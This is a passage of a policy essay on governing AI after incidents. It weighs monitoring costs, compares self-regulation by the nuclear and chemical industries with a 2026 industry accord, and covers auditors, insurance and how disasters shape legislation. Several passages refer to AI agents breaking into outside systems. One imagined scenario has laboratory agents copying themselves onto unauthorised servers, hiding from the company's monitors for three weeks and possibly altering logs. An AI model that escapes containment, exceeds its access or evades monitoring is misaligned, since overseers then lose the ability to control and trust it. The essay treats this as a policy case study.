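Running the agents costs the developer $100 million a year, so monitoring adds $20 million. Setting it up costs $10 million, and false alarms cost customers $10 million a year in interrupted work. The model will stay on sale for two more years.

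cost = 10 + 2 × (20 + 10) = $70 million

Without monitoring, the chance of a serious incident is 2 per cent a year. An incident would cause $5 billion of damage, and monitoring would prevent half of such incidents.

benefit = 2 years × 0.02 × 0.5 × $5,000 million = $100 million

The requirement passes if the yearly chance is 2 per cent. At 1 per cent, the benefit falls to $50 million and the requirement fails. The benefit equals the cost at 1.4 per cent.

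Engineers can measure the computing cost, and testers can stage attacks to estimate roughly how many incidents a monitor would catch. Economists could estimate the damage from a particular kind of incident, though their estimates would be open to dispute. But nobody can yet estimate the yearly chance of a serious incident. Under a standard statistical rule, n years without an event give 95 per cent confidence only that the yearly chance is below about 3/n. To show that it was below 1.4 per cent, a regulator would need about 214 model-years without a serious incident, for example twenty models in use for almost eleven years each. By then the models and their uses would have changed too much for the figure to be meaningful.

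Nuclear regulators can estimate the chance of a meltdown by combining the failure rates of pumps, valves and power supplies, although those estimates are uncertain too. They also have a set dollar value for the harm. The NRC values each person-rem of radiation dose avoided at $5,200. A person-rem is one rem received by one person, or a tenth of a rem received by each of ten people. The agency got that figure by multiplying $9 million, its value for preventing one death, by a risk of 5.8 cancer deaths per 10,000 person-rem.

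Again with invented inputs, suppose a repair reduces the chance of a major release by 1 in 100,000 a year at a reactor with twenty years left to run. If a release would expose the surrounding population to 5 million person-rem, the repair avoids an expected 1,000 person-rem, worth $5.2 million before counting contaminated land. An owner can dispute the 1 in 100,000 estimate but not the dollar value of a person-rem, and two plants with the same risk get the same answer.

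No comparable unit exists for harm from AI. A regulator could set a price for a stolen customer record or an hour of hospital downtime, which would make its decisions more consistent, but it would still have to guess how often such losses would occur. A strict cost-benefit test would therefore favour whichever side did not have to prove the probability. For monitoring and other measures that are cheap and easy to reverse, the law should let the regulator act on a documented judgement that protection is inadequate, and review the requirement after six months. The cost-benefit test makes more sense for retraining or retiring a model, where a wrong decision would cost customers much more.

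## Leaving the industry to police itself

Engineers at a leading AI company usually know its models better than any official does. A regulator might therefore let companies set their own safety requirements and check their own compliance, which is largely what the US government has done since the break-in at Hugging Face. The best precedent for doing this well is the American nuclear power industry. The chemical industry tried something similar a few years later, with much worse results.

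### The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations

In December 1979, nine months after the Three Mile Island accident, the utilities that ran American reactors founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). No law required this, though the Kemeny Commission had just urged the industry to set its own safety standards and inspect plants against them. Every company with a working reactor joined.

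Roughly every two years, an INPO team that includes experienced staff on loan from other plants spends about two weeks at each plant, watching the operators work. Its confidential report goes to the company's chief executive and since the 1980s has come with a rating from 1 (best) to 5. At a yearly meeting, INPO shows the chief executives how their plants compare, so the head of a badly run plant has to face colleagues who know about it. INPO also monitors plants between visits, and a company can compare its reactors with the rest of the industry's on a shared digital platform, according to the American Nuclear Society's *Jeff Place on INPO’s strategy for industry growth*.

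A poor rating also costs a utility money, because the utilities' mutual insurer, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, considers INPO's ratings when it sets premiums. The insurer covers damage to their plants and the cost of buying electricity while a plant is shut. Devanney, a blogger who thinks far better of INPO's inspectors than of the NRC's, argues that an American plant outside INPO would find it nearly impossible to get insurance. Under the Price-Anderson Act, which governs liability for nuclear accidents, the owners of all reactors may also have to help pay for a large accident at any one of them.

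The NRC can read INPO's reports but doesn't publish them. In 1992 a federal appeals court allowed it to withhold them from a campaign group, reasoning that companies would stop volunteering such material if it became public. The two bodies work closely together, and they jointly prepared the NRC's *Tenth National Report for the Convention on Nuclear Safety* (2026), which describes US reactors to other governments. This closeness gives INPO's criticism more weight with plant owners, but outsiders have to take the quality of the inspections largely on trust.

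The case of Peach Bottom, a Pennsylvania plant run by Philadelphia Electric, showed how much INPO depended on the regulator. INPO had criticised the plant's management for years without much effect. In March 1987 the NRC ordered the plant to shut down after learning that operators had been sleeping in the control room. INPO's president, Zack Pate, then sent Philadelphia Electric's directors a scathing assessment of the company's recovery plan, and its two most senior executives soon left. His assessment was effective partly because the company couldn't restart the plant until it had satisfied the NRC.

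### Rees's explanation and the doubts about it

The fullest account of INPO is *Hostages of Each Other*, by the political scientist Joseph Rees. The title describes the utilities' position after 1979, when each knew that another company's accident could close its own plants. Rees calls the result "communitarian regulation", in which the companies developed a shared idea of how a responsible operator behaves and pressed one another to live up to it. Many of INPO's early leaders came from the nuclear navy and brought its strict habits with them. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report* also cites this shared risk as the utilities' motive, and adds that they gave INPO enough authority to press for change at any one of them.

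Claims Journal's *Nuclear Safety Model May Prove Useful for Oil Industry* (2010), written as the oil industry sought a model after the Deepwater Horizon disaster, likewise credits the chief executives' involvement and private peer review more than penalties or public embarrassment. It reports that American reactors ran about 60 per cent of the time a year after Three Mile Island and more than 90 per cent by the late 2000s. Operators have fewer emergencies to mishandle when a plant breaks down less often, so the increase is some evidence of better safety.

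This record is weak evidence of how much INPO contributed. Over the same years, the NRC was making plants carry out the TMI Action Plan, and many reactors changed owners. Davis and Wolfram (2012), in *Deregulation, Consolidation, and Efficiency*, found that plants increased their output by about 10 per cent when electricity markets opened to competition and fewer, larger companies took over the reactors. Nobody can compare members with non-members either, because every operator joined.

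A plant can also increase its running time by compromising safety. In 2002 workers at Davis-Besse, the Ohio plant that had the near-accident of 1977, found that acid had eaten a large hole in the lid of the reactor vessel, leaving only a thin steel lining to hold in the pressure. The owner had persuaded the NRC to let the plant run past the date by which the agency wanted it inspected. The corrosion had gone on for years, and both INPO and the NRC had missed it.

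INPO probably made American reactors safer. It gave operators a way to learn from one another's faults, which they badly lacked in 1979, and Peach Bottom shows that it could help remove bad managers. But the evidence doesn't separate INPO's effect from the NRC's, so it doesn't show that INPO would have worked alone.

### Responsible Care after Bhopal

In December 1984 toxic gas leaked from a Union Carbide pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, and killed thousands of people. Canadian chemical companies responded the next year with a programme called Responsible Care, and the main American trade association adopted it in 1988. Members had to accept codes on matters such as preventing accidents, reducing pollution and talking to people who lived near their plants. At first they assessed their own progress and reported it to the association, which did not publish results for individual companies.

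Many chemical companies stayed out, so researchers could compare members with non-members, which INPO's universal membership prevents. King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, followed about 3,600 plants owned by some 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996. They took each plant's emissions from a federal register and weighted them by toxicity. They estimated what a plant of that size and type would normally emit, and tracked how each plant's emissions changed relative to that estimate.

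Companies that were dirtier than their peers were more likely to join, and after joining they improved more slowly than non-members. The association evidently did not require companies to be clean to join, and it did not expel members for falling short. A dirty company could therefore benefit from the programme's reputation without doing much to clean up.

Large, conspicuous companies were also more likely to join, and they may have differed from other companies in ways the study did not account for. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does Industry Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, tried to correct for this for 1988 to 2001. They found that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by about 16 per cent compared with similar plants outside the programme.

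By contrast, *Testing the Effects of Self-Regulation on Industrial Accidents* (2013), by the same two economists, estimated that membership of Responsible Care prevented about three accidents a year for every 100 plants, a fall of roughly 70 per cent. The most likely reason for the difference is that an explosion wrecks the company's own plant and kills its own workers, while routine pollution mostly harms the neighbours. On this reading, Responsible Care helped companies avoid losses they already wanted to avoid. An AI developer similarly has a stronger interest in keeping its agents out of its own servers than out of somebody else's.

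The association made outside certification compulsory in the mid-2000s. The accident study's data run to 2010 and include some certified years, but most of the period came earlier, so the result can't be credited to the certifiers. Certification is also limited because the certifier checks a company's management system, and a company can have an excellent procedure for reducing emissions and still not reduce them much.

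### What separates the two cases

Companies in both industries had a shared reputation to protect, so that alone is not enough to make self-policing work. It may even encourage companies to improve their image instead of their plants. *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors* (Barnett and King, 2008) found that after Responsible Care began, an accident at one chemical company did less damage to the share prices of the others. The programme had reassured investors while its members were cleaning up more slowly than non-members.

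INPO sent experienced operators to inspect nuclear plants, whereas chemical companies in Responsible Care at first assessed their own compliance. A poor INPO rating could raise a plant's insurance costs and embarrass its chief executive, but a Responsible Care member that ignored the codes risked very little.

The regulators' powers differed too. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) could close any reactor, while the Environmental Protection Agency could punish illegal pollution, but the federal register that King and Lenox used also counted legal releases. The size of the group also mattered. A few dozen utilities could know one another's records, and INPO now has 27 members, according to the NRC's treaty report. The chemical association had well over a hundred members, and many more chemical companies did not belong to it.

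Two cases can't show which of these conditions mattered most, since nearly all of them favoured INPO. Peach Bottom is the best evidence, because the peers and the inspections were the same before and after March 1987, and the change came when the regulator intervened. The utilities also had an advantage that AI developers lack, because most were local monopolies and a visiting engineer from another utility was not competing for their customers.

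### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and six technology executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's name for AI. Dario Amodei signed for Anthropic, Sundar Pichai for Google, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Jensen Huang for the chip maker Nvidia, Greg Brockman for OpenAI and Elon Musk for xAI, part of SpaceX. According to press accounts summarised in *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (Stan, 2026), the idea came from Zuckerberg, who raised it with the House speaker, Mike Johnson, at a state dinner and then circulated a draft. Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Jeff Bezos of Amazon attended the lunch where the others agreed to the accord, but their companies did not sign.

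The one-page accord sets out four layers of control, which *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes in detail. The accord originally had no dates. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that the companies agreed on some at a meeting with the administration's AI task force on 3 December.

| Layer | What companies should do | Date agreed in December |
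|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Monitor models' abilities and alignment during training and use, including hacking, biological and chemical risks, and prevent unintended access to other systems | Publish a plan by 31 December 2026. Have minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027 |
| Internal checking team | Confirm that the controls work and that someone fixes any faults | Form the team by 31 December 2026 |
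| External auditor | Assess independently whether the controls work | Hire one by 31 December 2026. No date for finishing an audit |
| Board committee | Receive reports from the internal teams and the auditor, and see that faults are fixed | Aim to hold a meeting by 31 January 2027 |

The Accord has merits. Its first layer covers models in training, where the trouble at OpenAI began. Neither Executive Order 14409 nor the EU's duty to report incidents covers that stage. The companies also agreed to the Accord within weeks of the worst disclosures, much faster than Congress could have passed a law. Shri Narayanan, an engineering professor at the University of Southern California, told the Associated Press that it balances regulation with the freedom companies need to innovate, including on safety. David Sacks said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety (Basu, 2026, *Trump's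 AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*).

Sacks, who did not sign the Accord, claimed more for it than signatories Amodei and Zuckerberg, who both called it a start. The text says its steps might later become law. Narayanan's colleague Robin Jia doubts that it is wise to put so much faith in self-policing when the consequences of hacking incidents will grow as models improve. Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center argues that only legal liability, regulation and an end to the race between developers can reduce the risk. Jia and Pascal spoke to Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026) for *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, which also notes that the companies were already taking some of the promised steps or had promised them before.

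### How the Accord compares with INPO

The Accord is most like INPO in its small membership. Its six companies can all meet together and know one another's records. But every American reactor operator belonged to INPO, while Microsoft, Amazon and all the Chinese developers are outside the Accord. Anyone with enough chips can train a powerful model without joining.

The signatories share a reputation, though less completely than the nuclear utilities did. Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI have all disclosed tests in which models reached systems they should not have, and a disaster at any of them would probably bring tighter rules for everyone. Until then, though, a developer can gain from a rival's embarrassment. A business that loses confidence in OpenAI can move its work to Anthropic within days, whereas a household near Three Mile Island could not easily switch utilities.

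Trump told reporters that the companies are "going to be policing each other" (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026, *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*). Under the accord, the signatories will meet regularly to agree standards and best practices, but no company will inspect another. Their reluctance to allow such inspections is understandable, since a visiting engineer from a competitor could learn how the next model works. A neutral body could employ the inspectors instead and bar them from joining a rival for a year or two. The standards due in January are described as "internal", which suggests that each company may choose its own.

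The Accord states no consequences for a company that ignores it (The News International, *Can Trump's voluntary AI safety agreement be enforced?*, 2026). Trump called it "morally binding". The Federal Trade Commission might be able to charge a company with deceiving consumers if the company publicly promised an audit and never held one. The commission's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, is one of the task force's vice chairs. Such a charge would punish a false statement, though, so a company could avoid it by promising little.

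The weakest point is Washington's readiness to step in. In October, Stan's *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* reported that the task force, chaired by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, had told developers to report incidents and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated." But on the day of the signing, Trump promised never to stifle the technology, and the vice president praised working with AI companies instead of regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord*). The export order against Anthropic in June showed that officials can act harshly, but it gave developers little idea of what would provoke them to do so again. It therefore can't back self-policing the way the NRC's known power to close a plant backed INPO.

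Another problem is that the task force may finish before any auditor has reported. It adopted its charter on 15 October and has 120 days to advise on AI policy, according to *White House’s AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026). That period ends in mid-February, less than two weeks after the companies' last deadline. The task force has also commissioned a study of AI risks from the president's science and technology council, which Sacks co-chairs.

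On these conditions, the Accord looks much more like the early years of Responsible Care than like INPO. The Atlantic Council's *What could make AI self-regulation work?* (2026) similarly concludes that the Accord needs binding enforcement or federal oversight. The Accord is only two months old, however, and INPO also took several years to build up its ratings and its influence over managers. But unlike the Accord, INPO had the backing of a federal regulator, the NRC, from the first day.

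### Private auditors

External auditors could do the most to make up for the lack of peer inspection. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) describes a serious audit as one in which the auditor would check a developer's safety claims using confidential information, such as training records, the model's internals and interviews with staff. The auditor would examine the whole company, including models used only internally, because harm can occur before any customer has access.

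They propose four levels of assurance. At the first level, the auditor relies heavily on what the company provides and can draw conclusions mainly about particular systems. This is the best current practice, and they recommend it as a minimum for frontier developers. At the second, which they want the leading companies to reach soon, the auditor sees more confidential material, relies less on the company's word and looks at risks across the company. At the fourth, the auditor could rule out serious deception by the company. Nobody yet knows how to audit at the third or fourth level.

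The Accord does not specify how thorough an audit must be, so a company could meet the December deadline by hiring a firm for a narrow check of one model. Such a check would reveal little about a containment failure in the company's test environment. METR's inquiry at OpenAI was much more thorough, but its agreement excluded the company's safeguards. Six companies also have four weeks to find auditors, and Brundage and colleagues warn that the supply of competent firms must grow quickly without a loss of quality. An audit can go out of date within days or weeks as a developer changes its models, so Brundage and colleagues want some continuous monitoring and a new review after any serious incident.

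Companies usually choose and pay their own auditors, and an auditor who reports too many problems may lose the client. Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and colleagues (2013) tested a remedy in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors*, an experiment with 473 industrial plants in the Indian state of Gujarat. Under the existing system, auditors often reported pollution just below the legal limit when it was above it. For a random half of the plants, the researchers assigned the auditor, paid the fee from a central fund and had other people repeat some of the measurements. These auditors were 80 per cent less likely to pass a plant falsely, and the plants they audited then reduced their pollution.

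Pollution inspectors in Gujarat could measure smoke from a chimney, but AI auditors have no reading that is as simple to repeat. Still, nothing about AI prevents the task force from assigning auditors and collecting the fees. Brundage and colleagues suggest several milder safeguards, including disclosure of financial ties and a waiting period for people who move between developers and auditors. They also want a body that audits the auditors and can withdraw their accreditation. Congress created such a body for the auditors of company accounts in 2002, after Enron's auditor had approved misleading figures while earning large consulting fees from the company. Some of the paper's contributors work for organisations that assess AI models and would benefit from more auditing, though their proposals would also put those organisations under closer supervision.

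Illinois law would require some developers to undergo audits from 2028. Until then, an auditor who finds a dangerous fault can tell the company's board, but the Accord does not require anyone outside the company to act on the finding.

### Insurers as private regulators

Insurers could impose the penalty that the Accord lacks by charging careless developers more or refusing to cover them. Whether insurance reduces harm depends on how well insurers set their prices, as an example with invented figures shows.

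Suppose a small developer has $2 billion in assets and a 1 per cent chance each year of causing $20 billion of damage. Better security would cost $40 million a year and halve that chance.

damage prevented = 0.005 × $20 billion = $100 million a year

saving to the uninsured company = 0.005 × $2 billion = $10 million a year

The security is well worth its cost to society, but the company won't buy it, because it can't lose more than it owns and somebody else would bear the other $18 billion. Economists call such a company judgment-proof. If the law required it to insure the full $20 billion, and the insurer cut the premium by $100 million for better security, the company would buy the security. But if the insurer charged every developer the same premium, the company would save nothing by being careful. The public would then be worse protected than with no insurance, because of moral hazard,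 the tendency of insured people to take less care.

Trout (2025) argues in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* that insurers overcome moral hazard only under particular conditions. They help most with rare catastrophes that harm outsiders. Customers already punish a company for a defective product, but they have less reason to leave one whose AI agents broke into a stranger's network. Trout favours a legal insurance requirement limited to such catastrophes and a few major developers. A single specialised insurer, preferably a mutual owned by the developers, would cover them all. The law should also bar a developer from using an insurer that it alone owns, since nobody outside the company would then be checking it.

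Trout thinks a broad requirement for ordinary AI insurance would be worse. Competing insurers can underprice a risk to win business, and critics of regulation by insurance have found cases where insurers encouraged clients to comply superficially or hide information. Trout works for a company that insures AI, but it did not fund the article, and his proposal would not obviously favour such a company over a mutual.

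The judgment-proof argument is weaker for the largest developers. Basu reports that OpenAI was seeking funds at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion, and that Anthropic's leaked prospectus described a path to more than $2 trillion. Either could probably raise $20 billion to pay for an accident, though a valuation isn't cash and would fall steeply after a disaster. For these companies, Trout's other reasons matter more, particularly the race for market share and founders who are too confident in their own safety work. An outside insurer might correct for overconfidence, but it could hardly stop a race if winning were worth more than any premium.

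Insurers would also have to price a risk with hardly any accident record. The nuclear utilities' mutual had few accidents to learn from either, but it could use INPO's ratings to tell good plants from bad ones. An AI mutual would need similar inspections, and it would have a reason to pay for good ones, because a lenient auditor would cost it money. It would also make each developer share the cost of the others' accidents, as the Price-Anderson Act does for reactor owners. Anthropic would then have a financial interest in the security of OpenAI's test environment, even if the two companies never let each other's engineers visit.

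Such a mutual is unlikely to form by itself. Trout expects policymakers would have to require it, and Brundage and colleagues report that insurers have been asking governments to let them exclude AI risks from their policies. A major accident would probably make insurers keener to exclude them. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, insurers withdrew cover for terrorism, and it became widely available again only after Congress agreed in 2002 to share the losses.

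## Which response is likely, and what overreaction and paralysis cost

Congress took fourteen months after the attacks of September 2001 to restore terrorism insurance, which is fast by its standards. It has changed nothing after many other disasters. Research on past disasters gives some idea of how Congress would respond to an AI incident. Researchers have also estimated how many people were harmed because a government did too much or too little about nuclear power and medicines.

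### Why some disasters change policy

Signé (2026), in *From agenda setting to policy adoption*, reviews research building on political scientist John Kingdon's 1984 theory. Kingdon thought that problems, proposals and the political mood mostly develop separately. A new policy becomes possible when the three come together during a short "policy window", which an accident or an election can open. Cairney and Zahariadis (2016) add that most windows close unused because politicians' attention moves on before anyone can work out a solution from scratch. People who already have a draft therefore have a large advantage, whether or not it fits the accident.

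Political attention to an incident doesn't guarantee a law. Some of the researchers Signé cites distinguish an agenda window, when politicians take up a problem, from a decision window, when they might adopt a policy. The Hugging Face break-in opened only an agenda window in Washington, where senators held a hearing but a bill stalled.

*After Disaster* (Birkland 1997) compares earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents to learn which events have this effect. The Exxon Valdez tanker spill of 1989 ended fourteen years of deadlock in Congress over oil spills. Television showed seabirds covered in oil, the ship's captain was accused of drinking, and Congress passed a law the next year. Three Mile Island had less concrete political results, because its effects were hard to see and people had already taken sides over nuclear power.

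Birkland's lecture slides *The Politics of Natural and Unnatural Hazards* (2005) list six American earthquakes between 1925 and 1994 that each changed policy. Birkland found only one hurricane, Andrew in 1992, that influenced state policy as much. Earthquake engineers and scientists were a large profession and pressed for a national programme, and their remedy was stronger buildings. Fewer experts pressed for action on hurricanes, and protection often meant unpopular limits on where people could build.

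*Policy Shock*, a 2017 book edited by Edward Balleisen and three colleagues, compares oil spills, nuclear accidents and financial crises in the United States, Europe and Japan. Its closing chapter, *Recalibrating risk* (Balleisen, Bennear and colleagues, 2017), notes that mass shootings in the United States and Hurricanes Katrina and Sandy arguably led to no significant change in regulation, while the acid rain programme of 1990 needed no crisis. The book mostly covers cases in which some change followed, so it can't show how often crises produce new rules. It is more useful for showing what kinds of change can follow. Conference slides by Wiener, one of the editors (*Recalibrating Risk*, 2014), list the possibilities, including replacing officials, demanding more disclosure, raising penalties, leaving the matter to insurers and splitting up an agency.

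### Five things to check after an incident

This research suggests five factors that anyone following the news can check.

- Whether people can see the victims. Named people in a lawmaker's own district count for more than a large financial loss.
- Whether the cause is clear. A good sign is that investigators, the company and its critics all describe the same fault.
- Whether a remedy exists on paper, as a bill or draft rule that officials could adopt within weeks. Its sponsors should be able to say how it would have prevented this incident.
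- Whether organised opponents can block it. It's worth looking for a senator, president or industry that has already stopped something similar.
- Who gets the blame. If the public blames a company, penalties and tighter standards are likely. If it blames the regulator, politicians tend to reorganise the regulator, as the Interior Department did in 2010 when it broke up its offshore drilling agency after the Deepwater Horizon disaster.

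The last factor is the least stable, because everyone involved tries to influence it. According to Birkland's slides, the airline ValuJet blamed a contractor after its 1996 crash. An AI developer could blame a customer or the supplier of its test software.

### What Americans want

American public opinion favoured stricter AI rules in the autumn of 2026. AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026) reports that 64 per cent of American adults thought so in late September, including 54 per cent of Republicans. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 86 per cent supported making AI companies meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development. Only 30 per cent wanted companies to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety, while 47 per cent preferred to slow down. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*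 (2026) also found that Americans wanted to slow AI rather than stop it.

Most people wanted regulation before the break-in. AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), a June poll by a group that campaigns for AI regulation, found that voters preferred mandatory standards to every alternative it offered. The more neutral Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact* found that 65 per cent thought the government had done too little. In Quinnipiac's September poll, 53 per cent expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, little changed since March. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) suggests people had become more worried, but the break-in doesn't seem to have created the demand for rules.

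This demand has not produced a federal law. One reason may be that neither party expects to gain much from it, since AP-NORC found that 39 per cent of adults trusted neither to handle AI well. Signé also cites a 2024 study by Schiff, which found that public attention to AI influenced Congress when people discussed the economy but not when they discussed ethics. The president has resisted a slowdown because of competition with China, though slightly fewer than half of adults consider that competition a high priority, according to *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026).

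### Three imagined incidents

In the first case, criminals use a popular hosted model to shut down payments at six banks for four days, causing $8 billion in losses but no deaths. In the second, a man with little scientific training uses a model's help to make a poison and kills 300 people. In the third, AI agents inside a developer's laboratory copy themselves to servers they have no permission to use and hide the copying from the company's monitors for three weeks. They harm nobody outside the company.

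| Factor | Attack on banks | Mass poisoning | Loss of control in a laboratory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visible victims | Millions of customers without money for a few days | 300 dead and their families | None |
| Clear cause | Partly. The banks' old software also let the criminals in | The poisoner is known, but experts dispute how much the model helped | Unknown for weeks, and the agents may have altered the logs |
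| Remedy already drafted | Identity checks for users of hacking tools | Several, from compulsory testing to an outright ban | Reporting duties and outside inspection, but no agreed technical repair |
| Organised opponents | Security firms and businesses that need the model | Probably quiet for some months | Developers, and a White House that opposes slowing down |
| Who gets the blame | The criminals first, then the banks and the developer | The poisoner and the developer | The developer |

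A capability-specific rule is the most likely response to the attack on the banks, with perhaps a two in three chance. Officials already have a classified benchmark for hacking, and they could restrict that ability without taking the model away from everyone else. They might withdraw the model for a few weeks first, as they did with Claude Fable 5. The main uncertainty is who sent the criminals. If it was a foreign government, politicians might decide that the United States needs to develop AI faster.

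The poisoning is the case most likely to bring both a pause and a new law. Letters containing anthrax killed five Americans in the autumn of 2001, and by the following June Congress had tightened controls on laboratories that held dangerous pathogens. The chance of some binding federal rule within a year of the poisoning seems to be about four in five, though it's much harder to predict which rule. Mass shootings also have visible victims and a known weapon, and they often bring no new federal rule. But gun makers have millions of customers who vote and would fight regulation. AI developers have plenty of money but no comparable group of voters. A hurried pause could also leave the model the man used available, for example if it was open-weight.

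After the loss of control, the most likely outcome is self-policing, which has about a three in four chance. The developer would pause some of its own work, and a state might sue. This forecast rests heavily on the events of 2026, which were similar but are only one case. Birkland's theory gives it some independent support. He defines a focusing event partly as one that the public and policymakers learn about at almost the same time, whereas a company learns first about an incident in its laboratory and can choose when and how to tell everyone else. The forecast also fits public opinion. In the Quinnipiac poll, 52 per cent of Americans worried more about people using AI to do harm, and 33 per cent worried more about AI agents acting on their own.

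These odds are rough judgements for the United States as it stood in December 2026, when most new rules needed Congress or a willing president. A licensing authority would change them. Three Mile Island led to only modest action in Congress, but the NRC already had the power to impose new requirements and halt licensing. With a similar authority for AI, a pause would be more likely in all three cases, including the attack on the banks, where it would be hardest to justify.

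### The cost of closing reactors

Germany's nuclear phase-out is among the best-measured examples of a possible overreaction. In *The Private and External Costs of Germany's Nuclear Phase-Out*, Jarvis, Deschênes and Jha (2022) used hourly power plant data and a machine-learning model to estimate what each plant would have generated if the reactors closed after Fukushima had kept running. They found that coal plants and imports replaced most of the lost electricity, and estimated that the phase-out cost society €3 billion to €8 billion a year, mostly from deaths caused by air pollution. They concluded that only someone who greatly overestimated the risk or cost of a nuclear accident would consider the phase-out worthwhile.

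A 2019 version of the study had estimated the cost at about $12 billion a year and the extra deaths at about 1,100 a year. The large difference between the versions shows how much the result depends on assumptions about pollution damage and the value of a life. Supporters of the phase-out also argue that it encouraged investment in wind and solar power, an effect that a study of existing plants would largely miss. The baseline matters too, because a 2002 law would have closed the reactors by the early 2020s if parliament had not extended their lives in 2010. These are good reasons to doubt the exact figure, but they don't change the basic finding that Germany burned more coal than it needed to and that people died from the resulting air pollution.

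Japan's reactors shut down one after another following the 2011 accident, and imported fuel raised electricity prices by as much as 38 per cent in some regions. Neidell, Uchida and Veronesi (2021), in *The unintended effects from halting nuclear power production*, compared regions where prices rose by different amounts. People used less electricity where prices rose more, and more of them died in very cold weather, presumably because they heated their homes less. An earlier version of the study attributed at least 1,280 deaths to higher prices in 21 large cities between 2011 and 2014. Those cities held 28 per cent of the population, so the same rate across the country would give:

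1,280 / 0.28 ≈ 4,600 deaths

The scaling-up is crude, since people in the countryside may heat their homes differently. There is also a rival explanation for part of the harm. *Energy Saving May Kill* (He and Tanaka, 2023) found extra deaths on very hot days and traced them mainly to government campaigns that urged people to use less air conditioning. It attributed most of the fall in electricity use to those campaigns rather than to prices. Both studies could be right, since one is mostly about winter and the other about summer. But they suggest that the government could have kept the reactors shut and still prevented many of the deaths, for example by subsidising heating for old people.

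A response that does a lot of harm isn't necessarily an overreaction, because the risk it removed might have been greater. Germany's review had found its reactors better protected than Fukushima's, and the country doesn't face comparable earthquakes or tsunamis. Japan does face them, and its nuclear regulator had just failed badly. Germany is therefore the clearer case of overreaction, even if more people died in Japan.

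Some writers fear a similar backlash against AI. *The United States Must Avoid AI's Chernobyl Moment* (2025), from the Washington think tank CNAS, cites an analysis that associates Three Mile Island with a 72 per cent fall in reactor construction worldwide. That association can't isolate the accident's effect, because the American industry was already in a slump. CNAS argues more convincingly that people who want AI to develop quickly have a strong interest in preventing the first disaster.

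Nobody has comparable figures for an AI pause. A business that lost its model might switch to an older, foreign or open-weight one with weaker safeguards, much as German power companies could turn to coal.

### The cost of explaining a warning away

The painkiller Vioxx, which the drug company Merck began selling in 1999, shows the harm that waiting can do. In 2000, a Merck trial with about 8,000 patients found roughly four times as many heart attacks among patients taking Vioxx as among those taking naproxen, an older painkiller. Merck said the difference arose because naproxen protected the heart. That was possible, and the trial had no placebo group that could have settled the matter. The FDA could not order a new warning label at the time and had to negotiate one, which took until April 2002. Merck withdrew Vioxx in September 2004, after another trial found more heart attacks and strokes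 with the drug than with a placebo.

In a 2005 paper in the *Lancet*, David Graham of the FDA and his colleagues applied the risks found in Merck's trials to the number of prescriptions in the United States. They estimated that Vioxx had probably caused between 88,000 and 140,000 extra cases of serious heart disease there. The figure covers all five years on the market, so some of the harm came before the warning, and some patients would have taken other risky painkillers instead. But even if the delay caused only a small fraction of these cases, it harmed many people. Because the victims looked like ordinary heart patients, the public never saw a disaster on any single day.

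The 737 MAX is a smaller but starker case from aviation. After the first crash, the FAA let the plane keep flying until there was a second crash, even though its own analysts expected more.

The FDA's handling of Vioxx before 2004 doesn't meet a strict definition of paralysis, because the cause was still in dispute. But a company that benefits from a dispute has little reason to settle it quickly. The FDA could have pressed for a trial to test Merck's explanation while a warning was already on the label. An AI regulator would face the same problem if a developer attributed an escape to a quirk of one test environment.

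### Whether warnings lead to good policy

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, give the main reasons for optimism. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they argue that even a powerful invention changes society slowly, because companies and institutions take years to adopt it, especially where mistakes are dangerous. Regulators therefore have time to learn from accidents, as they did with earlier technologies. The market also encourages caution, because Waymo has prospered while less careful driverless car companies have gone out of business. Narayanan and Kapoor would rather make society resilient to many kinds of failure than restrict who may build advanced AI, since drastic restrictions could concentrate power and make the world more fragile.

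Aviation's long record and California's ban on Waymo's freeway driving, which officials imposed after near misses, both support Narayanan and Kapoor. But their argument depends on dangerous uses spreading slowly. The agents that broke into Hugging Face were in a test that no customer had adopted, so slow adoption did not protect Hugging Face. Institutions also tend to learn after the damage. The nuclear industry improved greatly only after a core had melted, and it had missed the warning from Davis-Besse two years earlier. Narayanan and Kapoor's view therefore works best if a country can recover from the first serious AI accident.

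*The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Graham and colleagues, 2026) explains why experienced people ignore warnings. It takes its title from the sociologist Diane Vaughan's study of the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart in 1986 and killed its crew of seven. Engineers had seen hot gas damage the rubber seals in the booster rockets on earlier flights. Each safe landing made the damage seem more acceptable, and on the night before the launch, engineers who feared the effect of cold on the seals had to prove that the flight was unsafe. This could happen without anyone being reckless. Barkett and colleagues think AI companies are prone to the same drift because they compete intensely, treat each release without a disaster as evidence of safety, and largely set their own standards.

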